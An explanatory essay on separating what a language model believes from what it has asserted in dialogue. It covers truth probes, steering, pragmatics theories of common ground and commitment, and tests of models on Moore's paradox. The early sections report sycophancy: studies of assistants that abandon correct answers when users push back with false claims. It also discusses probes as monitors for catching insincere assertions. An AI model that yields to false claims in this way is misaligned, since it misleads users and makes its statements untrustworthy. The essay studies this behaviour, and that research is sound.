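# Separating what a language model believes from what it has asserted in a dialogue

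## What are the three things a truth reading could mean?

A truth probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal state and returns a score for whether a given sentence is true. Researchers have built such probes since about 2022, and *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes safety probes in general as a standard tool for monitoring models in real time. Truth probes often do well on test sentences, but it is harder to say what their scores measure during a conversation, because a sentence can then count as true in more than one sense.

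Suppose a user tells an assistant that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The assistant replies that the capital is Canberra. The user insists, and the assistant apologises and agrees that it is Sydney. A researcher then runs a probe on the sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia".

A probe of world truth, meaning whether a proposition is in fact true regardless of what anyone has claimed, would show "true" because Canberra is the capital of Australia. A probe of the dialogue record would show "false". The record consists of each speaker's commitments (what a speaker must publicly stand by, having asserted it) and the common ground (what the parties mutually treat as true). By the end, both parties have asserted that the capital is Sydney, which rules out Canberra.

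A probe of belief could show either "true" or "false" after the assistant gave in, depending on what happened inside the model. "Belief" here is an operational term for an internal state that tracks truth as the model represents it, coheres with the model's other states and guides what it does. If that state still favours Canberra and the assistant apologised only to accommodate the user, the probe shows "true". If the user's insistence changed the state, the probe shows "false". A single reading is therefore ambiguous either way. "True" rules out the record but fits both world truth and a belief that survived the pushback, while "false" rules out world truth but fits both the record and a belief that changed.

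The dialogue is ordinary. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) defines factual sycophancy with nearly the same script, in which the user makes a false claim, the model corrects it, the user pushes back, and the model then accepts that the user is right. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), users' false counter-claims turned initially correct judgments into wrong ones at rates from 13% to 27.5%, depending on the model. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found a much wider spread. On a set of questions where half of the user's suggested answers were correct, Claude Opus 5 adopted the suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%.

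When a model gives in to a user's false claim, its answer doesn't show whether its belief changed. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader, scoring factual correctness, would see it. The user's false claim pulled answers towards the wrong option by a similar amount in both conditions. This counts somewhat against the idea that the model knows the right answer and is flattering the user, but a model that carries forward whatever has been said in the conversation, no matter who will see the answer, would produce the same result. A model's written reasoning is also an uncertain guide to its beliefs. In a transcript from *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), a user who claims that Erdenet is the capital of Mongolia asks whether the capital is Ulaanbaatar. The model's reasoning takes for granted that it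 is, but the final answer is "false", apparently because the reasoning drifted from the question to the user's claim.

### Activations and probes

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, which each layer then revises. The list at a given token and layer is called an activation. Most probes discussed here use activations from the residual stream, which *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) defines as the running sum of layer outputs that a model passes from layer to layer. In the four models of that study, an activation has between 3,584 and 5,120 numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

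To train a probe, a researcher needs sentences with known truth values. Wu and Wei build theirs in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the matter. "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" is false. The model processes each sentence and the researcher saves an activation x, often the one at the last token. Logistic regression then finds a list of weights w, one for each number in x, and an offset b, so that

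p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

comes out near 1 for sentences labelled true and near 0 for sentences labelled false. The term w·x is a weighted sum: multiply each number in the activation by its weight and add up the results. Geometrically, w is a line through the space, the truth direction, and the score depends only on how far along that line the activation lies. Movement at right angles to w changes nothing. The name "truth direction" comes from the labels the researcher supplied, and it does not settle what the direction tracks.

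Probes are usually scored by accuracy or AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Accuracy is the share of sentences that fall on the correct side of a cut-off. AUROC is how often a positive example outscores a negative one, and it needs no cut-off. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking (*A Heckler in the Hidden State*, 2026). Wu and Wei report probe error, which is 1 − AUROC. On their truth sentences, with a million training labels and a probe that covers every layer and token, the error falls from 0.18 on a model with half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 0.056 on one with 72 billion. On the larger model, the probe ranks a random true sentence above a random false one about 94% of the time.

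A probe's high score can be misleading. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) points out that a probe with 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples will fit its training data perfectly whether or not there is anything to find. The paper therefore measures accuracy only on examples held out of training, and reruns the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels to see what accuracy is possible by chance.

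Another check is to measure how well wording alone separates true sentences from false ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies it to the truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023. When the probes were trained on sentences comparing two numbers and tested on sentences about Spanish–English translation, they reached an accuracy of 0.97, while wording alone gave 0.49. That gap is hard to explain without some fairly general signal. But when the probes were trained only on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences, accuracy was 0.55 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 0.07 on the 13-billion-parameter one. The probe on the smaller model got nearly every sentence backwards, so the direction it used did not track truth in general.

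### Where in a transcript to read

In a chat transcript, the activation at any token reflects only the text up to that point, so a researcher has to choose which tokens to read. Wu and Wei's simpler probe reads the last token of the text, which is presented as a user turn. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reads the last token before the reply begins, to capture the model's state just before it answers. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, averages over the tokens of the assistant's answer.

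Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, read the probe on the answer token itself. In the Australian case, a researcher using their method would add the question "Is Canberra the capital of Australia?" to the end of the conversation, write "Yes" into the assistant's turn, and read the probe on that word. The researcher would then do the same with "No", which gives a reading for both answers, including the one the model would not have chosen. Subtracting the wrong answer's score from the right answer's, and summing over many questions, gives a margin. A positive margin means that the correct answers lie further towards the "factual" end of the direction overall, and a negative margin means that the incorrect answers do.

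What the reading could mean also depends on the position where it is taken. In the user's turn, the Canberra sentence is the user's claim. At the word "Yes" in the assistant's turn, it is the assistant's own claim, and it contradicts what the assistant said a moment ago. World truth is the same at both positions, but the record of who has committed to what has changed.

Chat formatting can also shift scores. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained its probe on plain text without chat markers, then tested it on sentences in a chat format. The probe's direction still worked, but its offset moved. A fixed cut-off between "true" and "false" can therefore mislead even when the scores still rank sentences correctly, so the paper reports gaps between scores rather than the scores themselves.

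### Steering

A probe reads an activation without changing it. In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs and looks for a change in behaviour. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which steering nudged models towards truthful answers. In *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), Schouten, Bloem and colleagues used a variant in which they moved the activation of a premise along what they call a belief direction, then checked whether the reading on a later, related sentence changed as expected. Their results suggest that the direction causally affects how models draw inferences from context.

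Steering can show that a model uses a direction, which reading alone cannot. It is less helpful for working out what the direction represents. If adding the direction made the assistant answer "Canberra" again, that result would fit equally well with a belief that guides its answers or a running record that the model uses to answer.

### Why an empty context hides the difference

Researchers usually train truth probes on isolated sentences, with no conversation before them. Common ground exists even in this setting, because two people who have not yet spoken to each other already presume that they share general knowledge, such as that Paris is in France. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true, a competent model believes it, and any two speakers would presume that they share it. None of these holds for "Sydney is the capital of Australia".

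| Sentence and setting | World truth | Belief | Dialogue record |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra is the capital", no conversation | true | true | presumed shared |
| "Sydney is the capital", no conversation | false | false | presumed false |
| "Canberra is the capital", after the assistant gave in | true | unknown | contradicted |

When a researcher fits a probe to sentences like those in the first two rows, the labels are correct under all three headings, so the fit cannot show which of the three the probe's direction follows. More sentences of the same kind, a larger model, or a better AUROC would not help.

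Several research groups have noticed some version of this. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) concedes that truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted human beliefs and objective facts, since models learn mostly by imitating human text. Widely accepted beliefs are very close to what strangers presume they share. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first direction they found had more to do with which behaviour the model treats as correct than with the facts, although the two coincide in an ordinary prompt. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* adds that probes might be detecting coherence or likelihood.

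Activations could plausibly carry something like a record of what a text has stated. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) tried to decode this information from a model's activations. Their example is "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." A model has no prior knowledge of this Greg, so any decodable information about his job must have come from the context.

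Putting the sentences into a conversation helps only if the conversation makes the three readings differ. In Wu and Wei's sycophancy data, the user states a claim and the assistant agrees, whether the claim is true or false. The agreement is constant, so a probe that separates true claims from false ones must be detecting something other than agreement. But world truth and belief still coincide in such data wherever the model knows the facts.

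The distinction matters when someone uses a probe to check whether a model is sincere. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) lists linear probes among the ways to catch a model asserting what it internally represents as false, which requires a probe that reads belief. A probe that reads the record would fail to catch an assistant that says Australia's capital is Sydney while still representing it as Canberra, because the record contains "Sydney". A probe of world truth would flag an honest mistake as a lie.

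## How do linguists distinguish asserting, accepting and believing?

An assistant that gives in and says Australia's capital is Sydney has asserted it, but may or may not have changed its belief. People can also assert something without believing it. Since the 1970s, philosophers and linguists working on pragmatics, the study of how people use language in context, have modeled what an assertion changes. Their models specify fairly precisely what a dialogue record contains, which helps anyone looking for such a record inside a language model.

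### Assertion as a proposal to rule out worlds

Much of the later work starts from a model by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. In this model, a possible world is a complete way things might be, and a proposition is true in some worlds and false in others. The context set contains the worlds that the people in a conversation treat as still open. *Assertion Revisited* describes an assertion as a proposal to remove from that set the worlds where the asserted proposition is false.

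Suppose Ana and Ben are deciding whether to walk to the library, which has a café with its own entrance. The library and the café can each be open or closed, so there are four possible worlds.

| World | Library | Café | At the start | After "The library is open" | After "If the library is open, so is the café" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | open | open | live | live | live |
| w2 | open | closed | live | live | out |
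| w3 | closed | open | live | out | out |
| w4 | closed | closed | live | out | out |

Ana says that the library is open. That is true only in w1 and w2, so she is proposing to drop w3 and w4. Ben doesn't object, so they are dropped. She then says that if the library is open, the café is too. This conditional is false only in w2, so only w1 is left. The café is open in w1, so "The café is open" is now common ground, although nobody has said it. If Ben had objected to Ana's first sentence, w3 and w4 would have stayed in the set.

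Now suppose it is a public holiday and both places are shut. The actual world is w4, which Ana and Ben have ruled out in the dialogue. Ben knows about the holiday but kept quiet because he wants the walk. His beliefs leave only w4 open, Ana's leave only w1, and the context set is {w1}. The facts, Ben's beliefs and the dialogue record are separate, and only the first two agree.

An assertion also has an effect even if the hearer rejects it. Stalnaker (2002) points out in *Common Ground* that even a closed-minded listener who rejects everything he hears will come to believe that the speaker has said it. When Ana tells Ben that the library is open, the fact that she said so enters the common ground as soon as both have heard her, but the claim that the library is open enters only if Ben accepts it.

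Some propositions enter the common ground without anyone asserting them. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice says she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport, and Bob replies that the sister can take a bus. Bob has rejected the excuse, but it is now common ground that Alice has a sister. David Lewis named this process accommodation in his 1979 paper "Scorekeeping in a Language Game". He compared conversation to a baseball game, in which the score determines which moves are acceptable and each move changes the score. The score of a conversation includes what the parties presuppose and how precisely they are speaking. Unlike a baseball score, it tends to change so that whatever someone has just said counts as acceptable, as long as nobody objects.

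### Acceptance and belief

In Stalnaker's sense, to accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, ignoring for the moment the possibility that it is false. Belief is the most basic kind of acceptance, since the simplest reason to treat something as true is that one believes it. But one can also accept a proposition without believing it, as when a court presumes innocence to be fair or a debater grants a point to see where it leads.

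In Stalnaker's main example, Alice says at a cocktail party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he doesn't correct her because the drink is beside the point, and the conversation goes on as if the man had a martini. Alice and Bob might even both know that it is water, with each wrongly thinking the other is fooled. It would then be common ground that the man is drinking a martini, even though neither of them believes it.

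This is why Stalnaker defines common ground through acceptance. It is common ground that φ if everyone accepts φ for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts φ, everyone believes that everyone believes this, and so on. Every condition after the first requires belief, not just acceptance. Alice and Bob can pretend about the martini, but each must have real beliefs about what the other is treating as true, or they will misunderstand each other. Liars, too, must believe that their hearers have the information needed to interpret the lie.

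The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) reports that Stalnaker, in later work, called belief the default setting for acceptance. People usually accept what they believe, and they need a special reason to accept something they don't believe. The entry finds a flaw in how he applies this to a driver who is stopped for speeding and asks the officer whether there is some way to settle the matter right now. Both know that this is a bribe, and each knows that the other knows, but neither will acknowledge it. Stalnaker wants the bribe to be mutually believed without being common ground. But his definitions make belief a kind of acceptance, so anything mutually believed should also be common ground.

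The default itself is plausible. If it holds, most ordinary conversations are no better than isolated sentences at separating belief from the record.

### What is common ground made of?

Bart Geurts, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, sorts the existing answers into three accounts. One of them, the container view, treats common ground as a set of propositions, or equivalently as the set of worlds in which those propositions are all true, as in the table above. Stalnaker started with this view but later changed his mind considerably, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Ground in Pragmatics*.

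Geurts objects that a bare set of worlds can't distinguish common ground from information that two people merely happen to share. If Ana and Ben each hear on the radio that the library is open, and neither knows that the other was listening, the worlds compatible with what they share could be the same ones they would have reached by talking. The set also can't distinguish a promise from a prediction, because "I'll mow the lawn" removes the worlds in which the speaker doesn't mow it in either case. Defenders of the container view have added further structures beside the set, such as Paul Portner's to-do list, which commands extend, and Craige Roberts's stack of questions under discussion. Geurts calls these additions ad hoc, because nothing about a set of worlds leads one to expect them. His objection concerns how much the theory explains, and someone who only wanted to build a working record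 could accept that shortcoming.

On the mentalist view, common ground is a structure of mental states. Kent Bach and Robert Harnish use three levels of belief: both parties believe p, both believe that they both believe p, and both believe that this second condition holds. When Ana asserts to Ben that the library is open, the proposition becomes common ground only if they mutually believe that she is sincere and that he trusts her.

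Other mentalists set no limit on the number of levels, and the best-known objection is to their view. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson argued that a hearer would have to perform an infinite series of checks to tell mutual knowledge from knowledge that is merely shared. Geurts replies that nobody needs to check the levels one by one, since a short formula ("everyone believes it to level n, for all n") covers all of them. But he thinks there is a harder problem, which is that if common ground consists of infinitely many beliefs, the parties must actually have them all, and whether that is possible depends on what a belief is. Bach and Harnish avoid this problem by stopping at three levels.

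On the third, normative account, common ground consists of things like obligations and entitlements. Lewis gave an early version in his 1969 book on convention, using reasons to believe. A person can have a reason to believe something without forming the belief, so people can have infinitely many such reasons without mental strain. Geurts bases common ground on commitments between people.

One objection is that commitments may be poor evidence of what people think, because people lie. Also, if a speaker is committed to everything that follows from what she has said, she has infinitely many commitments and can match only a few of them with beliefs. Geurts answers that people form beliefs to match the commitments that matter to them in practice. Within that limit, he argues, commitment implies belief by default, and lying is an exception. He admits that the argument needs more work. *Intention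 and commitment in speech acts* (Harris, 2019) describes a rival general view of speech acts, called intentionalism. On that view, performing a speech act means acting with a communicative intention, and different kinds of speech act involve intentions to affect hearers in different ways.

Geurts thinks the mentalist and normative accounts will turn out to be complementary. Both accept that someone who promises to mow the lawn conveys an intention and takes on a commitment. If Geurts is right, a dialogue creates both obligations and beliefs about other people's beliefs, and the two usually match.

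### Commitment stores

The logician Charles Hamblin's 1971 model gave each participant in a dialogue a separate set of commitments, now usually called a commitment store, whereas Stalnaker's model had one set for everybody. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe distinguished six types of dialogue. One is persuasion, in which the parties try to resolve a conflict of opinion by arguing under rules.

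A commitment store is a running record of the propositions a speaker is committed to. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) uses commitment stores to track debates about British politics between people and language models, following rules that Henry Prakken published in 2006. "Claim" adds a proposition to the speaker's store, "concede" adds the opponent's proposition to it, and "retract" removes a proposition. "Why" changes no store, but it requires the other side to give grounds for the challenged claim or retract it. A language model classifies each sentence as one of these moves. It also judges whether two differently worded commitments mean the same thing, because the store is meant to hold propositions rather than exact wordings.

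These rules don't depend on what the debaters believe. The 13 students who took part agreed to argue from both the left and the right, so their stores presumably included claims they didn't believe.

The rule for "why" resembles the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion, on which someone who asserts p takes on a duty to justify p when challenged. In practice, this means a speaker is committed to p if it is fair to ask her "how do you know?" Farkas and Roelofsen (2012) instead describe a committed speaker as one who presents herself as taking p to be true in the actual world.

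Geurts adds an addressee. He writes Cxy(p) for "x is committed to y to the truth of p", and this lets him separate two responses that are easy to confuse. Suppose Fred tells Barney that he saw a squirrel on the roof. If Barney goes along with it, the two share the commitment:

Cxy(p) and Cyx(p)

If Barney instead asks whether Fred is sure, since he has never seen a squirrel in the neighbourhood, he doesn't take on the commitment himself. He does let Fred's stand:

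Cyx(Cxy(p))

Barney is committed to Fred's being committed. Geurts calls this "acceptance", by which he means a form of uptake, the hearer's side of the exchange. It is unrelated to Stalnaker's acceptance, which is the attitude of treating something as true.

Geurts then proposes that no commitment exists without this kind of uptake, so that Cxy(p) always implies Cyx(Cxy(p)). He models this on the act of promising. If Fred promises to mow the lawn and Wilma says he must be joking, he has made no promise that she can hold him to. Geurts adds a "stacking" principle, by which anyone committed to p is also committed to being so committed, or Cxy(Cxy(p)). Together, the two principles imply that both parties are committed to the proposition that x is committed to p. This is a shared commitment, which Geurts equates with common ground. So whenever one person is committed to another, it is common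 ground between them that this commitment exists. Beliefs differ in this respect, because two people can share a belief without knowing that they do.

### Separate lists and an issue on the table

Farkas and Bruce (2009), in *On Reacting to Assertions and Polar Questions*, combine Hamblin's separate lists with Stalnaker's common ground. In their model, the state of a conversation has these parts:

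- a list for each speaker, holding the propositions that she has publicly committed to and that the others do not yet share;
- the common ground, which holds what everyone has agreed on plus shared background knowledge;
- the "Table", a stack of the issues still open;
- a projected set of the common grounds that would settle those issues.

When Ana says that the library is open, that proposition, p, goes onto her list and the sentence goes onto the Table. The projected set becomes the current common ground plus p, but the common ground itself doesn't change yet. If Ben confirms, p goes onto his list too. It then moves from both lists into the common ground, and the issue leaves the Table. Confirmation is the default, so Ben's silence can count as confirmation.

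If Ben says that the library isn't open, not-p goes onto his list. The projected set then contains no consistent future, and the conversation is in what Farkas and Bruce call a crisis until one speaker backs down or both agree to disagree. The question "Is the library open?" puts the same issue on the Table but commits nobody to an answer, so Ben can say no without contradicting anyone. Romanian marks this difference with the particle *ba*, which can introduce the denial of a positive assertion but not a negative answer to a positive question.

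The best argument for keeping a separate list of each speaker's commitments is that speakers can agree to disagree. Ana's list keeps the claim that the library is open, Ben's keeps the claim that it isn't, and the common ground contains neither. Ana is still committed to her claim, but she can't go on to say "since the library is open, we can borrow the atlas", because that treats the claim as settled. A single shared set would record that both had spoken, but not which claim each speaker is still committed to.

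Farkas and Bruce stress that these changes happen whatever the speakers believe or intend. The lists would change in the same way if Ana wanted to provoke Ben into contradicting her, or if the two of them were putting on a show for an eavesdropper.

### One dialogue, turn by turn

Let p be "the library is open today". Ana believes p at first. Ben remembers that today is a public holiday and thinks the library is closed. The table lists all of each speaker's commitments, including any that have moved into the common ground.

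| Turn | Ana's commitments | Ben's commitments | Common ground | Ana's private belief | Ben's private belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana asserts that the library is open | p | none about p | Ana has claimed p | p | not p |
| 2. Ben challenges her by asking whether she is sure | p, and she owes a reason | none about p | Ana has claimed p | undecided | not p |
| 3. Ben gives up and concedes that it is open | p | p | p | undecided | not p |
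| 4. Ana takes her claim back | none about p | p | both have claimed p, and Ana has withdrawn | undecided | not p |

At turn 2, Ben's question reminds Ana of the holiday, so she stops believing p but remains committed to it. At turn 3, Ben concedes p to end the discussion, and p becomes common ground even though neither of them believes it. By turn 4, Ben is the only person on record as saying that the library is open, although he never believed it.

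The accounts disagree about some of the cells. At turn 1, Farkas and Bruce put p on Ana's list as soon as she speaks, while Geurts would wait to see whether Ben lets the commitment stand. Ben's question at turn 2 shows that he does. The disagreement at turn 3 is larger. On Bach and Harnish's definition, p is not common ground, because mutual belief requires both parties to believe it. On Stalnaker's definition, p is common ground if each takes the other to accept it.

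Farkas and Bruce leave retraction aside, so their model is not meant to cover turn 4. Their rule about agreement also makes the turn hard to handle. Once p has moved into the common ground, it is no longer on either speaker's own list, so a system that deleted p when Ana withdrew it would lose the fact that Ben still stands by it. The natural repair is to put p back on Ben's list. A system could also keep the history. *Assertions and Questions* represents a conversation as a sequence of states, and a rejection adds a new state that restores an earlier one. The rejected state stays in the sequence, so speakers can still refer back to what they said. Under the rules that Robinson and colleagues use, the dialogue would not have reached turn 4, because a debate ends when one side concedes the other's opening claim.

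### Where belief and commitment come apart

Lying is the familiar case of commitment without belief. The liar takes on the obligation to stand by p while thinking that p is false. A commitment account easily explains why others can hold him to his words, since the obligation doesn't depend on what he believes. Ben's concession at turn 3 is at least close to a lie, although he may not have meant to deceive anyone.

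Speakers can also mislead while committing themselves only to what they believe. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (Zheng, Li and Beaver, 2026) treats courtroom cross-examination as the strategic management of commitments. In one of its transcripts, a prosecutor asks an expert witness how many states and how many courts have refused to accept him as an expert. The witness answers that no state ever has. Asked again about courts, he mentions a case in which a line of testimony that depended on his was rejected. His first answer committed him only to the claim about states, but it may have suggested that no court had refused him either. A list of his commitments would be accurate but would leave out that suggestion.

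Someone who supposes p for the sake of argument accepts it without committing to it, and often without believing it. If Ana says "suppose the library is closed; then we should go to the park", Ben can't fairly ask how she knows it is closed, but he can ask why they should then go to the park, because she has committed herself to that step. A record of the dialogue has to keep the supposition separate from everything else and drop it when the argument ends, while keeping the conditional that the argument established.

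Fiction works similarly, but the acceptance lasts longer. Readers of a novel in which the town library burns down accept this for the sake of the story, and no one owes them evidence. A reader who later tells a friend that the library burned down, meaning in the novel, is committed to a claim about what happens in the book. The same sentence would be a different claim if the friends were talking about their own town.

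Someone who reads a sentence aloud need not even accept it. Ana reads out a notice on the door that says "The library is open". If Ben asks how she knows, she can say that she is only reading the sign. In J. L. Austin's terms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out in its discussion of assertion, Ana performs a locutionary act, the uttering of meaningful words in a grammatical construction, but not the illocutionary act of asserting.

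This matters for any theory that identifies assertions by their form. For Farkas and Bruce, a default assertion is a declarative sentence with falling intonation, and Ana's reading could have both features. To keep track of who has asserted what, a listener has to know whose words they are. The same problem arises in replayed conversations, where a researcher writes the assistant's side of a dialogue and places it in a model's context. The text has the form of the model's own assertions, although the model didn't produce it.

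In the 1940s, the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". Such a sentence can easily be true, since it may be raining while the speaker is indoors with the curtains drawn and has no idea. Someone else can say the same of her without sounding odd ("it's raining, but Ana doesn't believe it"), and she can say it herself later in the past tense, or even suppose it now. It sounds absurd only when she asserts it of herself in the present. The puzzle is why, since the sentence doesn't contradict itself.

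On a mentalist account, the speaker expresses a belief in the first half of the sentence and denies having it in the second. Commitment accounts need a rule linking commitment to belief to explain the absurdity, because "it is raining" and "I don't believe that it is raining" are logically consistent, and a commitment store checked only for consistency would admit both. Farkas and Bruce have such a rule, since by default they take a speaker's commitments to be among her beliefs. A hearer would apply that default to the first half of the Moore sentence, but the second half cancels it. Checking whether language models treat the sentence as odd is therefore one way to test whether they connect what someone asserts with what that person believes.

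### What a record would have to store

Each of these accounts implies something about what a system must store to keep track of a conversation, although none of the theorists was writing about neural activations. The last column uses Ben's insincere concession at turn 3 as a test case.

| Account | What the system must store | Is p common ground after turn 3? |
|---|---|---|
| Container | one set of propositions, with no speakers' names attached | yes |
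| Mutual belief (Bach and Harnish) | each party's beliefs, and beliefs about the other's beliefs, to about three levels | no |
| Mutual acceptance (Stalnaker) | what each party treats as true for this conversation, and beliefs about that | yes |
| Separate lists (Farkas and Bruce) | a list per speaker, the agreed propositions and the open issues | yes |
| Relational commitment (Geurts) | speaker, addressee and proposition, and whether the addressee lets the commitment stand | yes |

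A probe with a single truth direction gives one number per activation. That could be enough for the container account, where each proposition is either in the set or not. It is not enough for accounts that track speakers separately, because after Ana and Ben agree to disagree, a system has to represent that Ana stands by p, Ben stands by not-p, and nothing is settled between them. A language model that did this would need either a separate direction for each speaker or one direction whose reading depended on whose turn the activation came from. If researchers found neither, that would be evidence against the model keeping the kind of record Hamblin described, at least in a form that linear probes can read.

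Uptake and retraction add further requirements. On every account, an assertion that the hearer rejects should leave different traces from one that the hearer lets pass, even if the wording is identical. A state that registered only which sentences had appeared would not capture this difference. Neither would a state that registered only the most recent claim, which also would not distinguish a retracted proposition from one that nobody had ever raised.

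Stalnaker's account also complicates the contrast between belief and record, because it defines the upper layers of common ground as beliefs about what the parties accept. An assistant that tracked a conversation in this way would have a belief, in the operational sense, such as "we are treating Sydney as the capital". A probe that detected this state would be detecting a belief about the conversation, which a researcher could mistake for a belief about Australia.

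## Can models tell asserting from believing when they are asked?

Moorean sentences, such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", can be true but sound absurd when asserted. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on such sentences: eleven open-weight models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5.

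The experiment used 200 propositions about the state of ordinary objects, such as a gate. Each appeared in a Moorean sentence, a coherent control ending "but that's okay", and a contradiction ending "but it isn't". The models read that someone named Robin had made the statement and said whether it made sense.

Overall, the models accepted the coherent sentences most often, the contradictions least often and the Moorean sentences in between. People's answers followed the same order in an earlier study of the task. Haiku's answers did not follow this order when it reasoned before answering. Reasoning made every family stricter, but some more than others. Qwen and Haiku came to reject the Moorean sentences, while K2 and Gemma still accepted them about half the time.

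Moore's paradox is a textbook example, so a model could have memorised that sentences of this form are bad. Zheng and colleagues first reworded the sentences without changing their meaning, for instance by inserting a remark about another gate between the two halves. No model family accepted the reworded sentences more often than the originals, although a few individual models did.

They then kept the wording but changed the speech act. In the new setting, a teacher asks each student to read out the sentence on a worksheet and add a comment. Robin's worksheet has "The side gate is closed", and she says the same Moorean sentence as before. Robin isn't vouching for the first half, just as Ana isn't vouching for the notice she reads out from the library door. The table shows how much acceptance rose compared with a version in which students only make a comment of their own.

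| Sentence | Change with reasoning (points) | Change without reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Moorean, with the first half on the worksheet | +53 | +40 |
| Coherent | +6 | +15 |
| Moorean, with the first half not on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

The last row is the important control. Robin says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" in the same classroom, but she isn't reading the first half from anything. If the classroom setting alone had made the models more lenient, they would have accepted this sentence much more often too. Most didn't, so they were responding to whether Robin was asserting or reading.

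### Do the judgements come from reasoning about the speaker?

A model could reach these judgements by working out what Robin would have to know and believe to say such a thing, or by recalling a rule about Moore's paradox and applying it. To distinguish these possibilities, Zheng and colleagues used the Rational Speech Act framework, a mathematical model in which a speaker chooses words to suit her situation and a listener infers the situation from her words.

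Robin can say that the gate is closed, that it isn't, that she doesn't know, or the Moorean sentence. The probability that she says u in situation s is

S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / N(u)

Here A is 1 if the norms of speech let her say u in that situation and 0 if they don't. N(u) is the number of situations in which u is literally true, so the formula favours sentences that narrow things down. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A listener then reasons backwards, weighting each situation by its prior probability P(s):

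L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

The norms matter because literal truth gives the wrong answer twice in the four basic situations.

| Robin's situation | Is the Moorean sentence literally true? | May she say it if people assert only what they believe? | May she say it if people assert only what their evidence supports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate is closed, and she has checked and believes it | no | no | no |
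| The gate is closed, but she has no evidence and no view | yes | no | no |
| The gate is closed and looked closed, but a nagging feeling makes her believe it isn't | yes | no | yes |
| The gate is open, she knows it, and she is reading "closed" aloud from her notes | no | yes, as she is reading | yes, as she is reading |

In the reading case, Robin may say either "The gate is closed" or the Moorean sentence. The first is literally true in three of the four situations and the second in two, so their weights are 1/3 and 1/2. After rescaling, she says the first 40% of the time and the second 60%.

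The researchers asked the models why Robin might have said each sentence and reduced their answers to twelve situations. Each model then did two separate tasks. As a speaker, it saw a situation and rated how likely Robin was to say each sentence. As a listener, it saw a sentence and rated how likely each situation was.

As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models mostly followed the belief norm. When Robin had seen that the gate was closed but believed it wasn't, they predicted that she would say it wasn't. K2 with reasoning fitted the evidence norm equally well. When Robin had no view, no model predicted that she would say the gate was closed or utter the Moorean sentence.

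The listener ratings didn't match the speaker ratings. Many models ruled out the Moorean sentence when Robin had seen that the gate was closed but believed it wasn't, yet as listeners they accepted that situation as a possible source of the sentence. With reasoning off, the listeners in each model family accepted between 2% and 34% of the situations that speakers in the same family had ruled out. With reasoning on, they accepted between 27% and 58%.

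The models' written reasoning suggests that they were recalling a rule. With no context, the models rejected the sentence in 70% of the reasoning traces by naming the paradox or stating that sincere assertion implies belief. When the context made the sentence acceptable, the models mostly reinterpreted it, for example as a report of what the notes say. No trace contained an inference from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could assert. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

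That conclusion is open to a few objections. One is that the scoring turned graded ratings into yes or no and treated a small speaker rating as zero. With reasoning on, Haiku's speaker gave the Moorean sentence about 7% in the nagging-feeling case, which was scored as ruling the sentence out. If the small ratings are kept and all twelve situations are equally likely beforehand, the formula predicts that Haiku's listener will give that case about 9%. The listener gave it 15%, which is a mismatch but hardly a contradiction. The objection is weaker for the largest Gemma model, whose listener gave the reading-aloud case 25%, while the same calculation predicts 63%.

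The study also compares the models' ratings with a theory rather than with ratings from people doing the same two tasks, and people might be inconsistent too. The rule the models recall, that sincere assertion implies belief, correctly describes how the two are connected. A model that applies it to assertions and relaxes it for reading aloud has some grasp of the difference, even if it learned the rule from philosophy texts. The evidence against speaker-based reasoning is therefore more convincing for some models than for others, and it is weaker than the evidence that models respond to the speech act.

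### When the user believes something false

A simpler test is whether a model can report a user's belief that the model knows to be false. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), by Mirac Suzgun and colleagues, introduced a benchmark for this called KaBLE. One task is "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The answer is yes whether or not X is true, because the user has just said so. The models tested did much better on third-person tasks, about what someone like Mary believes (80.7%), than on first-person ones (54.4%).

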